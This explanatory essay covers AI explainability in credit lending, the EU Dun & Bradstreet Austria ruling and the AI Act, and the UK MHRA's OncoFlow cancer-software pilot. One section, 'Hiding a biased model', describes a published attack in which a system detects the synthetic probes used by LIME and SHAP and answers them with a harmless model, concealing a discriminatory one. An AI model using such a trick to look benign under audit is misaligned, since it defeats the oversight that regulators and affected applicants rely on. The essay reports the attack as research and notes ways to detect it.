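Two inputs require only four averages, but each additional input doubles the number, so 30 inputs require more than a billion. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values with a manageable amount of computation. For models built from decision trees, which are common in lending, it can use the trees' structure to avoid going through every combination.

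SHAP users must also choose how to fill in the missing details. One version draws them from the comparison group regardless of what is already known about the applicant. This can create improbable people, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The other draws them only from people who resemble the applicant on the known inputs. This avoids improbable combinations but can assign importance to an input that the model never uses. If a model uses income but not job title, knowing that someone is a surgeon still changes the expected score, so SHAP assigns some importance to job title.

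That share would be a serious error in a refusal letter, because the lender must report factors it "actually considered". Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither version is right for every purpose. They tested both versions on credit data and biological data, and a different one did better on each. This is a fair defence of the method, but the user has to know which version the software runs.

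LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies most like the original counting most. The weights in the sum are the explanation. The sum is an approximate model, of the kind the CFPB's withdrawn footnote referred to. The quality of the explanation depends on how closely the sum follows the real model near the applicant, and on how the user defines "near".

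### The FinRegLab and Stanford tests

In a large project, FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school to test explainability tools on a range of credit underwriting models. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes the tests, which used products from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools, including SHAP.

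*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a paper on part of the results, lists three standards. Fidelity means faithfulness. Consistency is, roughly, whether explanations of the same behaviour agree. Usability is whether the information helps a lender with a legal task, such as writing a refusal notice or finding a less discriminatory model.

The fidelity of an explanation is hard to measure because nobody has a known correct explanation of a complex model to compare it with. FinRegLab (2023) concluded that researchers can still evaluate explainability tools systematically. For example, they can erase the inputs that a tool ranks highest and check whether the score changes, which works for credit files as well as for X-rays.

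The main finding was that some tools could reliably identify the inputs that mattered for various regulatory purposes, including in complex models. This is good evidence against dismissing all post hoc explanations of credit decisions, and it is stronger than any evidence from the heat-map studies of medical images. Credit models are easier to explain because their inputs have names and an analyst can change them one at a time.

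Only some of the products are reliable, so a lender can't assume that the one it bought is. It also can't assume that a tool that did well on one model will do well on another. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence than success in a test of fidelity. Two products that use the same formula and comparison group will agree even if both are badly suited to the decision, and three unfaithful tools may outnumber one faithful one.

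### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues measured how often common explanation methods contradict each other. They compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME, on several datasets, one of them German credit records. For each pair of methods, they checked whether both picked the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether an input raised or lowered the model's output. The methods often disagreed, and most of the 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed had run into the problem in their own work.

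Practitioners have no dependable way to settle these disputes. O'Shaughnessy notes that they tend to favour methods that seem more consistent, more recent or better founded in theory, or that match their own intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because it favours plausible explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a plausible explanation may not be faithful to how the model works.

Defenders of these methods can reply that much of the disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either a recent default or very heavy debts, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other is still enough for a refusal. A method that removes one input at a time would therefore give each an influence of zero, while Shapley values would divide the influence equally between them. Both descriptions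 are accurate, and an analyst who understood the methods would expect the difference.

For a refusal notice, though, the Shapley split is plainly better, because the one-at-a-time test would produce a letter with no reasons at all. But if the same applicant asked whether paying off her debts would get her the loan, the one-at-a-time test would correctly show that it wouldn't. Lenders need to decide what a ranking is for before they choose a tool. Otherwise they can pick the ranking that is easiest to defend, the danger that Bordt, Finck and colleagues saw in explanations between parties with opposing interests.

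### Hiding a biased model

A dishonest lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but looks harmless when examined with LIME or SHAP. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020).

Both tools work by feeding a model many artificial applications, which often look unlike real ones. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise the artificial applications. Their system then sent real applications to a model that decided based on a protected trait, such as sex or race, and artificial ones to a model that used something innocuous. Because the tools were mostly testing the second model, their explanations often listed the innocuous input as the main influence and concealed the protected trait.

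The attack took deliberate effort, and the study doesn't suggest that lenders do it. Versions of the tools that generate more realistic applications, or that use the model's structure directly, would be harder to fool. An examiner with the source code might find the detector. The lender's records would also show the biased decisions that real applicants received, so comparing approvals for men and women with similar finances could expose a bias that a SHAP ranking had missed.

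The result matters most when a lender provides the explanation and nobody else can examine the model. A ranking that shows no improper inputs is then weak evidence that the model does not use them.

### What mathematics rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2024) proves several limits that apply even if everyone is honest and the software works perfectly. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average, as −0.125 and −0.175 did above. It is linear if its values for two models added together equal the sum of its values for each model.

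If a model's only input is income, its average score is 0.50 and an applicant scores 0.20, a complete method must attribute −0.30 to income. That figure doesn't show whether a small pay rise would raise or lower the applicant's score. It would be the same for a model whose scores rise steadily with income and for one whose scores dip just above the applicant's salary before rising again, as long as both average 0.50 and give the applicant 0.20.

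Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem persists with many inputs. They assume that the user has to infer the model's behaviour from the attributions, and that the model belongs to a class flexible enough for the score to curve up or down near the applicant's inputs, as neural networks easily are. Under these conditions, using the attributions to work out how the score responds to a change may be no better than guessing at random. The same is true of using them to find spurious inputs or to advise people on how to get a better result.

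This worst-case result shows that no such method can guarantee a useful answer for every model in the class, but a method may still work well for many real ones. Lenders can also rule out the troublesome models by building theirs so that a higher income never lowers the score, all else being equal. An applicant scored by such a model would know the direction of income's effect in advance, but not its size.

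Shapley values can also be defended on legal grounds, because Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal but not to explain how a factor counted. A Shapley value describes how the applicant's score came to differ from the average, which is close to what the regulation requires. The theorems don't show that this description is wrong, but they do undermine the hope that notices will teach people how to improve their credit, because that depends on knowing how the score would change if an input changed.

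Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing what a pay rise would do by entering a higher income and running the model again. Repeated trials of this kind can outperform much more complicated attribution methods. They are also the basis of counterfactual explanations, which describe the change that would have altered a decision.

Rao (2025) describes a more general limit in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treating an explanation as a simpler model that imitates the original. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. An explanation that matched the original on every possible input would therefore be equally complex, so a simpler explanation must differ from the original on at least one input. Rao concludes that no system of regulation can have unlimited AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow, and negligible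 error all at once.

The argument is sound, but it is a weak objection to refusal notices, because each notice covers one applicant and Rao also shows that an explanation for a limited region of a model can be accurate there and much simpler than one for the whole model. Regulators can also give up the first of the three goals by pushing lenders towards simpler models. Regulation B may already do this, since O'Shaughnessy reports that its requirements make lenders cautious about using complex algorithms.

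Researchers are also trying to repair the Shapley approach. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva discuss examples in which even exactly calculated SHAP values mislead people about which inputs matter more. They attribute the problem to the quantity the formula averages, *v*(*S*) in the equation above, and propose a replacement that avoids it in all the known examples. Their version still depends on someone deciding what counts as influence.

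### Whether the score was right

A ranking of inputs can be accurate even when the score it explains is wrong. Suppose the applicant's credit file contains a loan that belongs to someone with a similar name, and this debt lowers her score by 0.175. The Shapley value correctly measures the debt's effect on the model's score, but the refusal may still be a mistake because the debt isn't hers.

The notice could still help the applicant, because its mention of heavy debts gives her a reason to check her file. She would have to find the error herself, from her own knowledge of what she owes, because the tool cannot distinguish a real debt from a false one.

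Finding out whether the model predicts repayment well requires performance testing. Under the official comments on credit scoring, which the CFPB reissued in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lenders that use age as a predictor are expected to revalidate their systems regularly. One suggested check is to calculate the share of borrowers in each score band who fell behind on their payments. If people with high scores default as often as people with low ones, the system has failed to predict repayment, however clear its explanations are.

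Lenders have a harder time checking for this kind of mistake than hospitals do, because a lender never learns whether someone it turned away would have repaid. The Michigan researchers could find out whether patients without a sepsis alert later developed sepsis. A lender can tell from its records that it lent to too many people who defaulted, but it has much less information about the good borrowers it refused, who are the people the reasons rule is meant to help.

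### Protected traits and their substitutes

Lenders rarely need to ask for an applicant's race to discriminate by it, because a postcode, a type of shop or a first language can stand in for it. If race is not an input, its Shapley value is zero by definition, and no one can run the test that Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggested, which is to resubmit the application with a different race.

An explainability tool may report that postcode lowered an applicant's score by 0.10. One lender's model could produce that figure because people in her area default more often, whatever their race. Another lender's model could produce the same figure because postcode predicts default only by separating racial groups. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs data on applicants' race, or an estimate of it, to check whether postcode still predicts repayment within each group. The analyst can also compare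 approval rates and look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups, which is one of the tasks for which FinRegLab tested its tools.

A change to Regulation B in July 2026 affected how much weight such evidence carries in court. The regulation had long recognised disparate impact, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate business justification. The CFPB removed this basis for liability on the grounds that the Act's text doesn't provide for it. Neutral criteria are now unlawful only if they are substitutes for a protected trait "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of that trait.

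Critics told the agency that disparate-impact claims were especially important for automated lending, where intentional discrimination is hard to prove. Supporters of the change replied that lenders would still be liable for intentional discrimination, and one industry group accepted that evidence of unequal effects might help prove it. Both points seem right, but the change makes a claimant's task considerably harder. A statistical test can show that postcode stands in for race, but not that anyone chose it for that reason.

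The new rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A separate case in Washington, DC also seeks to strike it down (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). Disparate-impact claims remain available in mortgage lending under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, and under some state laws.

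For claims under the amended Regulation B, the most useful evidence may be the records of how developers built the model. If a developer kept an input after finding that it correlated with race and barely improved the predictions, an email or a test log might reveal why. A ranking of the inputs behind one refusal would show only that the model used that input.

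## A refused phone contract in Vienna: what counts as an explanation in EU law

A US lender must tell a refused applicant which factors counted most against them. The EU's law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also lets people ask how a computer reached a decision about them. The leading case on what the answer must contain began with a refused phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

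A mobile operator in Austria refused a phone contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. An automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret excused it from telling her more, and lost in October 2019. According to paragraph 20 of the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how her score came about.

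The information CK received showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her on the grounds that she might not be able to afford €10 a month (paragraph 27).

Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the 2019 ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new. She sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who listed what the company owed her: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

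In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how much CK was entitled to know. It also asked whether the information had to be detailed enough for her to check its accuracy, and what should happen if it contained trade secrets or other people's data.

### The ruling

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The regulation's preamble mentions one, but its binding articles require only "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, still describes scholars as divided.

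The Court of Justice sided with those who see a full right, finding "a genuine right to an explanation" (paragraph 57) because people cannot contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. CK can require the company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form (paragraph 58).

A company cannot meet its duty to explain just by handing over a complex formula or algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). A complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining (paragraph 61). CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how it used them.

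Paragraph 62 suggests that the Vienna court could find it a sufficient explanation to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, paragraph 74 requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. Paragraph 75 rules this out because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

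The judges were less clear about how CK could check that an explanation was true. The Vienna court had warned that, without such a check, any company could supply false information. The Court of Justice noted in paragraph 63 that CK has a separate right to verify her personal data, but it did not require the company to show her the expert's list of other scores. Since such a list involves other people's data, the authority or a court would probably have to check it.

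### How a counterfactual explanation works

The information described in paragraph 62 closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) give the example of telling a refused loan applicant that five years in work would have been enough. They credit the idea to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who wanted to give people useful advice while keeping a model's exact workings secret.

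Suppose a phone company starts every applicant at 40 points. It adds 3 points for each year at the current address and 1 point for each €100 of monthly income, and subtracts 12 points for each unpaid bill. It accepts anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant has lived at her address for two years, earns €1,800 a month and has one unpaid bill on file. Her score is 40 + 6 + 18 − 12 = 52, so the company refuses her.

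To find a counterfactual, an analyst first decides which inputs may change, then alters them and runs the model again:

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two more years at her address | 58 | Refused |
| Three more years at her address | 61 | Accepted |
| €800 more income a month | 60 | Accepted |
| One more year and €500 more a month | 60 | Accepted |
| No unpaid bill | 64 | Accepted |

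Four of these changes would have got her the contract, and all four make true explanations of the same refusal. The analyst usually wants the smallest change, but years, euros and bills have no common unit. One solution is to divide each change by the typical spread of that input, *s*, and add up the results:

*d* = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′| / *s*ᵢ

*x*ᵢ is the applicant's real value for input *i*, and *x*ᵢ′ is the altered one. If the typical spread among the company's customers is six years for time at an address, €1,000 for income and one for bills, then three more years at her address gives a distance of 3/6 = 0.5. An extra €800 of income gives 0.8, and removing the bill gives 1. The address change has the smallest distance, so the letter would mention her address. If the analyst measured spreads across all adults instead, and their incomes varied by €2,000, the distance for the income change would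 fall to 0.4 and the letter would mention her income. As with Shapley values, the choice of comparison group can change the explanation.

The answer also depends on which changes the analyst treats as possible. The applicant can't make three years pass, so a company that wants to give practical advice might leave out her address. It would certainly leave out her sex and date of birth, but the expert in CK's case gave both as examples of data the company might have used. "You would have been accepted if you were a man" would be excellent evidence of discrimination, even though the applicant couldn't act on it. An analyst who searched only for changes she could make would miss it.

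Fresz and colleagues doubt that counterfactuals alone explain enough of a decision for people to object to it, and they recommend adding a ranking of the inputs that mattered. The Court of Justice was more lenient a year later. Paragraph 62 of its ruling allows a national court to accept an account of what would have changed the result. Having both the counterfactual and the ranking is better for someone who wants to challenge a refusal. In the example, a letter that mentioned only income would give the applicant no reason to suspect that the company had an unpaid bill on her file.

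### What the explanation can prove

If the letter did mention the bill and she had paid it, she could use her right under the GDPR to have the wrong data corrected, without knowing anything about algorithms.

An explanation can also reveal that a company describes one process and uses another. CK could see that her very good score did not fit the refusal. In paragraph 65, the Court of Justice held that if the actual assessment differed from the one described to her, the company must explain the difference.

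A counterfactual makes this kind of check more precise because it is a prediction. If the phone company claims that the applicant would have been accepted with three more years at her address, an official can enter that change and run the model. If the result is still a refusal, the company's account is wrong. An acceptance would support the account for that change, but the account could still be wrong about other inputs. The test requires the version of the model that made the original decision, so the company must have kept it.

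Such a finding could justify an order for a better explanation, a correction or a new decision by a person. It could also support a claim for compensation under the GDPR, but it would not show how well the scoring rule works.

Even if people who have just moved house pay their phone bills as reliably as everyone else, the explanation about the applicant's address would still be accurate, because the company does deduct points for a recent move. To find out whether it should, the company could accept 200 people who scored between 50 and 59 and see who pays. If 190 of them did, the company would be turning away 19 good customers for every bad one in that range by setting the threshold at 60, but its refusal letters would be the same as if only 20 had paid.

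### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires a system's maker to design it so that the businesses using it, which the Act calls deployers, can "interpret a system's output". Fresz and colleagues, who quote this wording, consider the requirement vague and hope that technical standards will clarify it.

Article 86 of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

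The GDPR right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 requires only that the decision be based on the system's output, so it could also help someone refused by an employee who had consulted a score. Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already provides the right.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the ruling in CK's case should guide the interpretation of Article 86. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, wants official guidelines to ensure that explanations help people spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of proper validation. Explanations would then include some performance evidence, but this requires a very broad reading of the phrase "main elements of the decision".

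In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

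The delay covers only Chapter III, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. On that reading, people can already use Article 86. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so a company could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027. If the right already applies, deployers may have to explain systems that their makers do not yet have to make interpretable.

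Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender's unchanged scoring system could therefore stay outside Article 86 indefinitely, although the GDPR would still cover its fully automated decisions.

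### Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good. They identify four purposes for which the law requires decision-makers to give reasons:

- to make decisions better and fairer;
- to help people challenge decisions;
- to respect the people involved as autonomous human beings;
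- to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

The first purpose depends on how people behave. A judge who has to write down her reasons thinks more slowly and worries about what colleagues and higher courts will think of them. These pressures don't affect an algorithm, and another program usually generates the explanation afterwards. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that the duty to explain might influence designers, but expect the effect to be small.

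They also think explanations do little to help people challenge a decision. Most methods produce clues that an expert has to interpret, and an ordinary person may struggle even with a bar chart. The company providing the explanation also often has interests opposed to those of the person challenging the decision. As for autonomy, they question whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's humanity.

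That leaves authority, which explanations strengthen too well. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research that found people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. An explanation could therefore persuade someone to accept a bad decision they would otherwise have questioned. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concede that they have no alternative.

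Fresz and colleagues are more constructive. They start from what European law needs an explanation to achieve, then work out what properties it must have. For someone refused a loan, the task is to understand the decision and object to it. The explanation must therefore:

- match what the model did;
- show why the result was a refusal and not an acceptance;
- be short enough for a layperson but complete enough to include what mattered;
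- come out the same each time the method runs on the same case;
- indicate how certain both the prediction and the explanation are.

The company also needs a procedure for handling objections. The requirements for product safety are different, because experts search the whole model for defects and can cope with longer and less consistent explanations.

This approach answers part of the objection about human decision-makers. Under a 2011 ruling by Germany's Federal Supreme Court, company directors who rely on outside expertise must check that the advice is plausible. Fresz and colleagues apply the same standard to directors who rely on AI. In such cases, the explanation goes to a person who can still change the decision and may be liable for a careless one. The argument doesn't help CK much, because her case may not have been reviewed by any such person.

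Fresz and colleagues also admit that current methods do not fully meet their requirements, especially the first. As a substitute, they suggest using several methods and checking whether the results agree, but they acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee a correct explanation.

CK's case gives some support to both sides. The company's first explanation, with its equal weights and very good score, was the kind of reassuring account that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear. But she noticed that it did not fit the refusal, and her right to an explanation let her take the matter to an authority and the courts. The remedy was slow, with more than five years between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment in Luxembourg. Other customers may receive a false explanation that does fit their refusal. They would have no reason to complain, so an authority would have to test companies'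 explanations without waiting for a complaint.

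## OncoFlow: a UK regulator tries out explanation methods

In 2024 and 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, worked with the company OncoFlow on explanations for cancer specialists. A doctor who uses decision software sees its explanation before treating the patient and can still overrule the software, whereas CK received her explanation after she had been rated. The doctor's explanation might therefore prevent harm, or cause it if the explanation is misleading.

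The project was part of the AI Airlock, a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies test products alongside the regulator without applying for approval. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) records 40 applications, of which four completed the pilot. The MHRA wanted to find out where its rules were unclear, and the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 do not cover explainability at all.

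### Extracting facts and matching treatments

NHS cancer specialists meet as a team to agree on each patient's treatment. Before the meeting, someone has to collect the facts from reports on tissue samples and scans and compare them with current treatment guidelines. In OncoFlow's software, one program extracts these facts and another then matches them to the guidelines.

The team worked with 9,000 histopathology reports (on tissue samples) and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients at one NHS trust, Barts Health. It used 80% of them for training and set aside 10% for testing and 10% for validation, or 1,200 reports each. It compared three designs:

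- hand-written rules that search the text for patterns;
- a large language model trained further on clinical data;
- a hybrid that used rules for simple items such as dates and a language model for harder ones, such as whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes.

The rules could find dates and numbers but couldn't connect a tumour's characteristics with findings described elsewhere. The final language-model version extracted facts with up to 90% accuracy, against a target of 80%.

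Rules also failed at matching patients to treatments. The team replaced them with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up passages in the guidelines and a language model bases its answer on them. The best version was 92% accurate at finding the relevant general guidelines and 100% accurate at finding the right drug protocols. The model hallucinated, or made something up, 3.4% of the time.

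These figures are hard to interpret because the MHRA doesn't specify what they count. If the 90% applies to single facts and a meeting needs ten facts about a patient, all ten would be correct only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), assuming errors are independent. The 3.4% could likewise be a share of statements, of summaries or of patients. All the reports came from one trust, so there was no external validation, and the Airlock team never had access to the test data. Current language models would probably extract facts more accurately than the ones OncoFlow used, but that would not show whether the explanations were any good.

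### The explanations, and what clinicians wanted

OncoFlow tried SHAP and LIME, which lenders use to rank the inputs behind a refusal, and SHAP-IQ, which also estimates how inputs act in combination. For extraction, the most influential features were distant metastasis (spread to other parts of the body) and HER2 status, which helps doctors choose drugs. Tumour size also had a strong effect, and which breast was affected had a more moderate effect. For treatment matching, LIME ranked lymph node involvement, the location of suspicious lymph nodes and tumour size highest.

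The team also had the model write out the steps behind its output, and the MHRA says this made errors easier to trace. The next section examines whether such written steps reflect how a model reached its output.

Sixteen clinicians answered a survey about what they wanted from explanations. Twelve rated understanding the AI's reasoning "extremely important", and only one would accept a recommendation without any reasoning. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were content with a brief summary. Fifteen valued knowing how the model weighted clinical features. All 16 wanted text combined with visuals, and none wanted the software to leave out its uncertainty. They expected more detail when the stakes were high.

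OncoFlow used these answers to refine its displays, a sensible use of a small survey. But clinicians who ask for a full breakdown may not read it in a busy meeting, and reading it may not help them judge the recommendation any better.

### Clear, consistent and possibly wrong

The project started from the hypothesis that a system's explainability can be verified by checking whether it gives "clear, comprehensible, and consistent justifications". A false explanation can meet that standard if it is easy to read and the same each time.

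The SHAP ranking has the same weakness. It is plausible, since an oncologist would expect metastasis and HER2 status to matter, but that doesn't show that it reflects how the model works. The MHRA doesn't describe any test of this, though the team could have changed a report from HER2-positive to HER2-negative and checked whether the output shifted as the ranking implied.

The project also did not test whether explanations helped anyone catch an error. That would require giving clinicians some wrong recommendations and showing explanations to only half the group. If clinicians caught 40% of the errors without explanations and 50% with them, detecting the difference reliably would take nearly 400 judgements of wrong recommendations in each group, or about 48 from each of the 16 clinicians. It would take even more judgements than that, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

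The guideline passages that OncoFlow quotes are more useful than the rankings because a doctor can open the guideline and check them. If a passage is missing or doesn't support the recommendation, the doctor has found an error without knowing anything about the model. But the doctor cannot tell from a quotation whether the software overlooked a better passage. Another Airlock product, SmartGuideline, produced no hallucinations on 436 medical questions when it retrieved guideline text, while a baseline model produced 23. However, SmartGuideline left out relevant information more often.

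OncoFlow also had trouble with conflicting or missing evidence. If a radiology report suggested metastasis and the pathology report didn't confirm it, the extraction program could give an unclear answer. With rare tumours, the matching program risked making confident suggestions that no guideline supported. The company responded by flagging uncertain outputs for a person to review, which works only if the software can detect which outputs are uncertain.

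The project's record-keeping may be its most valuable part for a court. OncoFlow logs each recommendation, the user's interactions and the source documents, all with unique identifiers. If a patient received the wrong drug, an expert could use the log, but not a SHAP chart, to find out whether the software misread a report, retrieved the wrong guideline or gave correct advice that the doctors rejected.

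### Doubts at the regulator's own workshop

On 18 March 2025 the MHRA held an online workshop on explainability with people from the NHS, government, universities and industry. The workshop used OncoFlow as its example. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes three kinds of explanation that participants discussed: a plain-language statement of how the product works, a display of the model's reasoning steps, and quantitative methods such as SHAP.

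Participants pointed out that SHAP and LIME rely on models of their own, which also need explaining. A doctor looking at a LIME chart must therefore understand both the cancer software and LIME. Earlier MHRA work had found that explanation tools often add a layer of interpretation without revealing how the underlying model works, and that this could increase human error. Some participants worried that a little knowledge would make users overconfident, while others worried that clinicians would doubt their own judgement when they overrode the software.

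The workshop also produced two suggestions for checking explanations, which were to see whether different methods agree and whether clinicians find the results plausible. Both checks can help spot anomalies, but neither establishes that an explanation is faithful to how the model works, and a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes how an expert group convened by the MHRA examined three models that predicted heart attacks from the records of 10,000 synthetic patients. A neural network was 97% confident that one low-risk patient was at high risk. LIME attributed this prediction to the patient's age (over 75), weight, and history of atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and stroke. The experts considered these reasons clinically valid, so a doctor who checked only whether the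 explanation made medical sense would have accepted the wrong prediction.

Another claim from the workshop was that interpretable models need not be less accurate. This seems fair for tables of patient data. In the same experiment, on heart attack data, simple logistic regression had an area under the curve of 0.90, well above the neural network's 0.80. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.96. The claim seems wrong for free-text reports, where OncoFlow's hand-written rules did far worse than its language models.

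The three models also ranked their inputs differently. Age came first for the random forest and second for the neural network, but was not in the top five for logistic regression. Regulators in the group concluded that developers should compare several models, and the inputs each relies on, before choosing one. Global rankings are useful for this comparison, but they do not show what causes heart attacks.

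The group then asked eight clinicians to assess ten patients before and after seeing the neural network's answers. Alattal and colleagues report that trust and diagnostic accuracy rose with explanations of individual cases, but that over-reliance on the AI was a concern. The design could not show that the explanations caused the improvement, because clinicians saw the model's answer, its confidence and the explanation together. The model was also wrong about only two of the ten patients.

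### Sound advice and biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. The study recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

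The clinicians first judged two cases alone, with an accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six cases with AI advice, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the advice. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points:

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
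|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Bad advice hurt clinicians' performance far more than good advice helped it. Clinicians lost 11.3 points with the biased model, and explanations recovered 2.3 of those points (before rounding), with a margin of error from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. So the study doesn't rule out that explanations help against bad advice, but even the most favourable figure in that range would recover less than two-thirds of the loss.

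The participants worked through written cases in a survey, and radiologists might have read the images more critically. Still, this is much better evidence than a preference survey, because the researchers counted how often the clinicians caught errors.

Later studies had similar results. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only 8 of 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when they also had heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons used the heat maps last, when practice should have helped them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to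 72.3%. Adding explanations did not raise accuracy significantly further, but it did increase clinicians' trust and confidence.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a more encouraging result, but all the AI advice in that study was correct. Anyone who follows correct advice gets the right answer, so such a test can't show whether an explanation informed people or merely persuaded them.

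These results weaken the reasoning behind the FDA's exemption for software whose basis a doctor can review, at least where the basis is a heat map. None of these studies tested quoted guidelines like OncoFlow's, which might work better because the reader can compare them with an outside source.

### Should a regulator ask for explanations at all?

Some researchers think that medical regulators should concentrate on testing whether AI tools work. London (2019) argued that doctors already use effective treatments, including some drugs, without knowing how they work, and that medicine should judge AI in the same way. On this view, insisting on explanations could lead to deaths if it pushed hospitals towards less accurate models. Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) accepted that explanations can help describe a model's general behaviour, but objected to using them for individual patients. Users often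 cannot tell whether such an explanation is sensible, they argued, and rely on intuition instead.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to these arguments and several others. They agree that explanations cannot replace rigorous testing, but see no need to choose between the two. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors later treat. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. The comparison with drugs also has limits, since hospitals let only specialists operate a radiography machine, partly so that the operator understands how it can fail.

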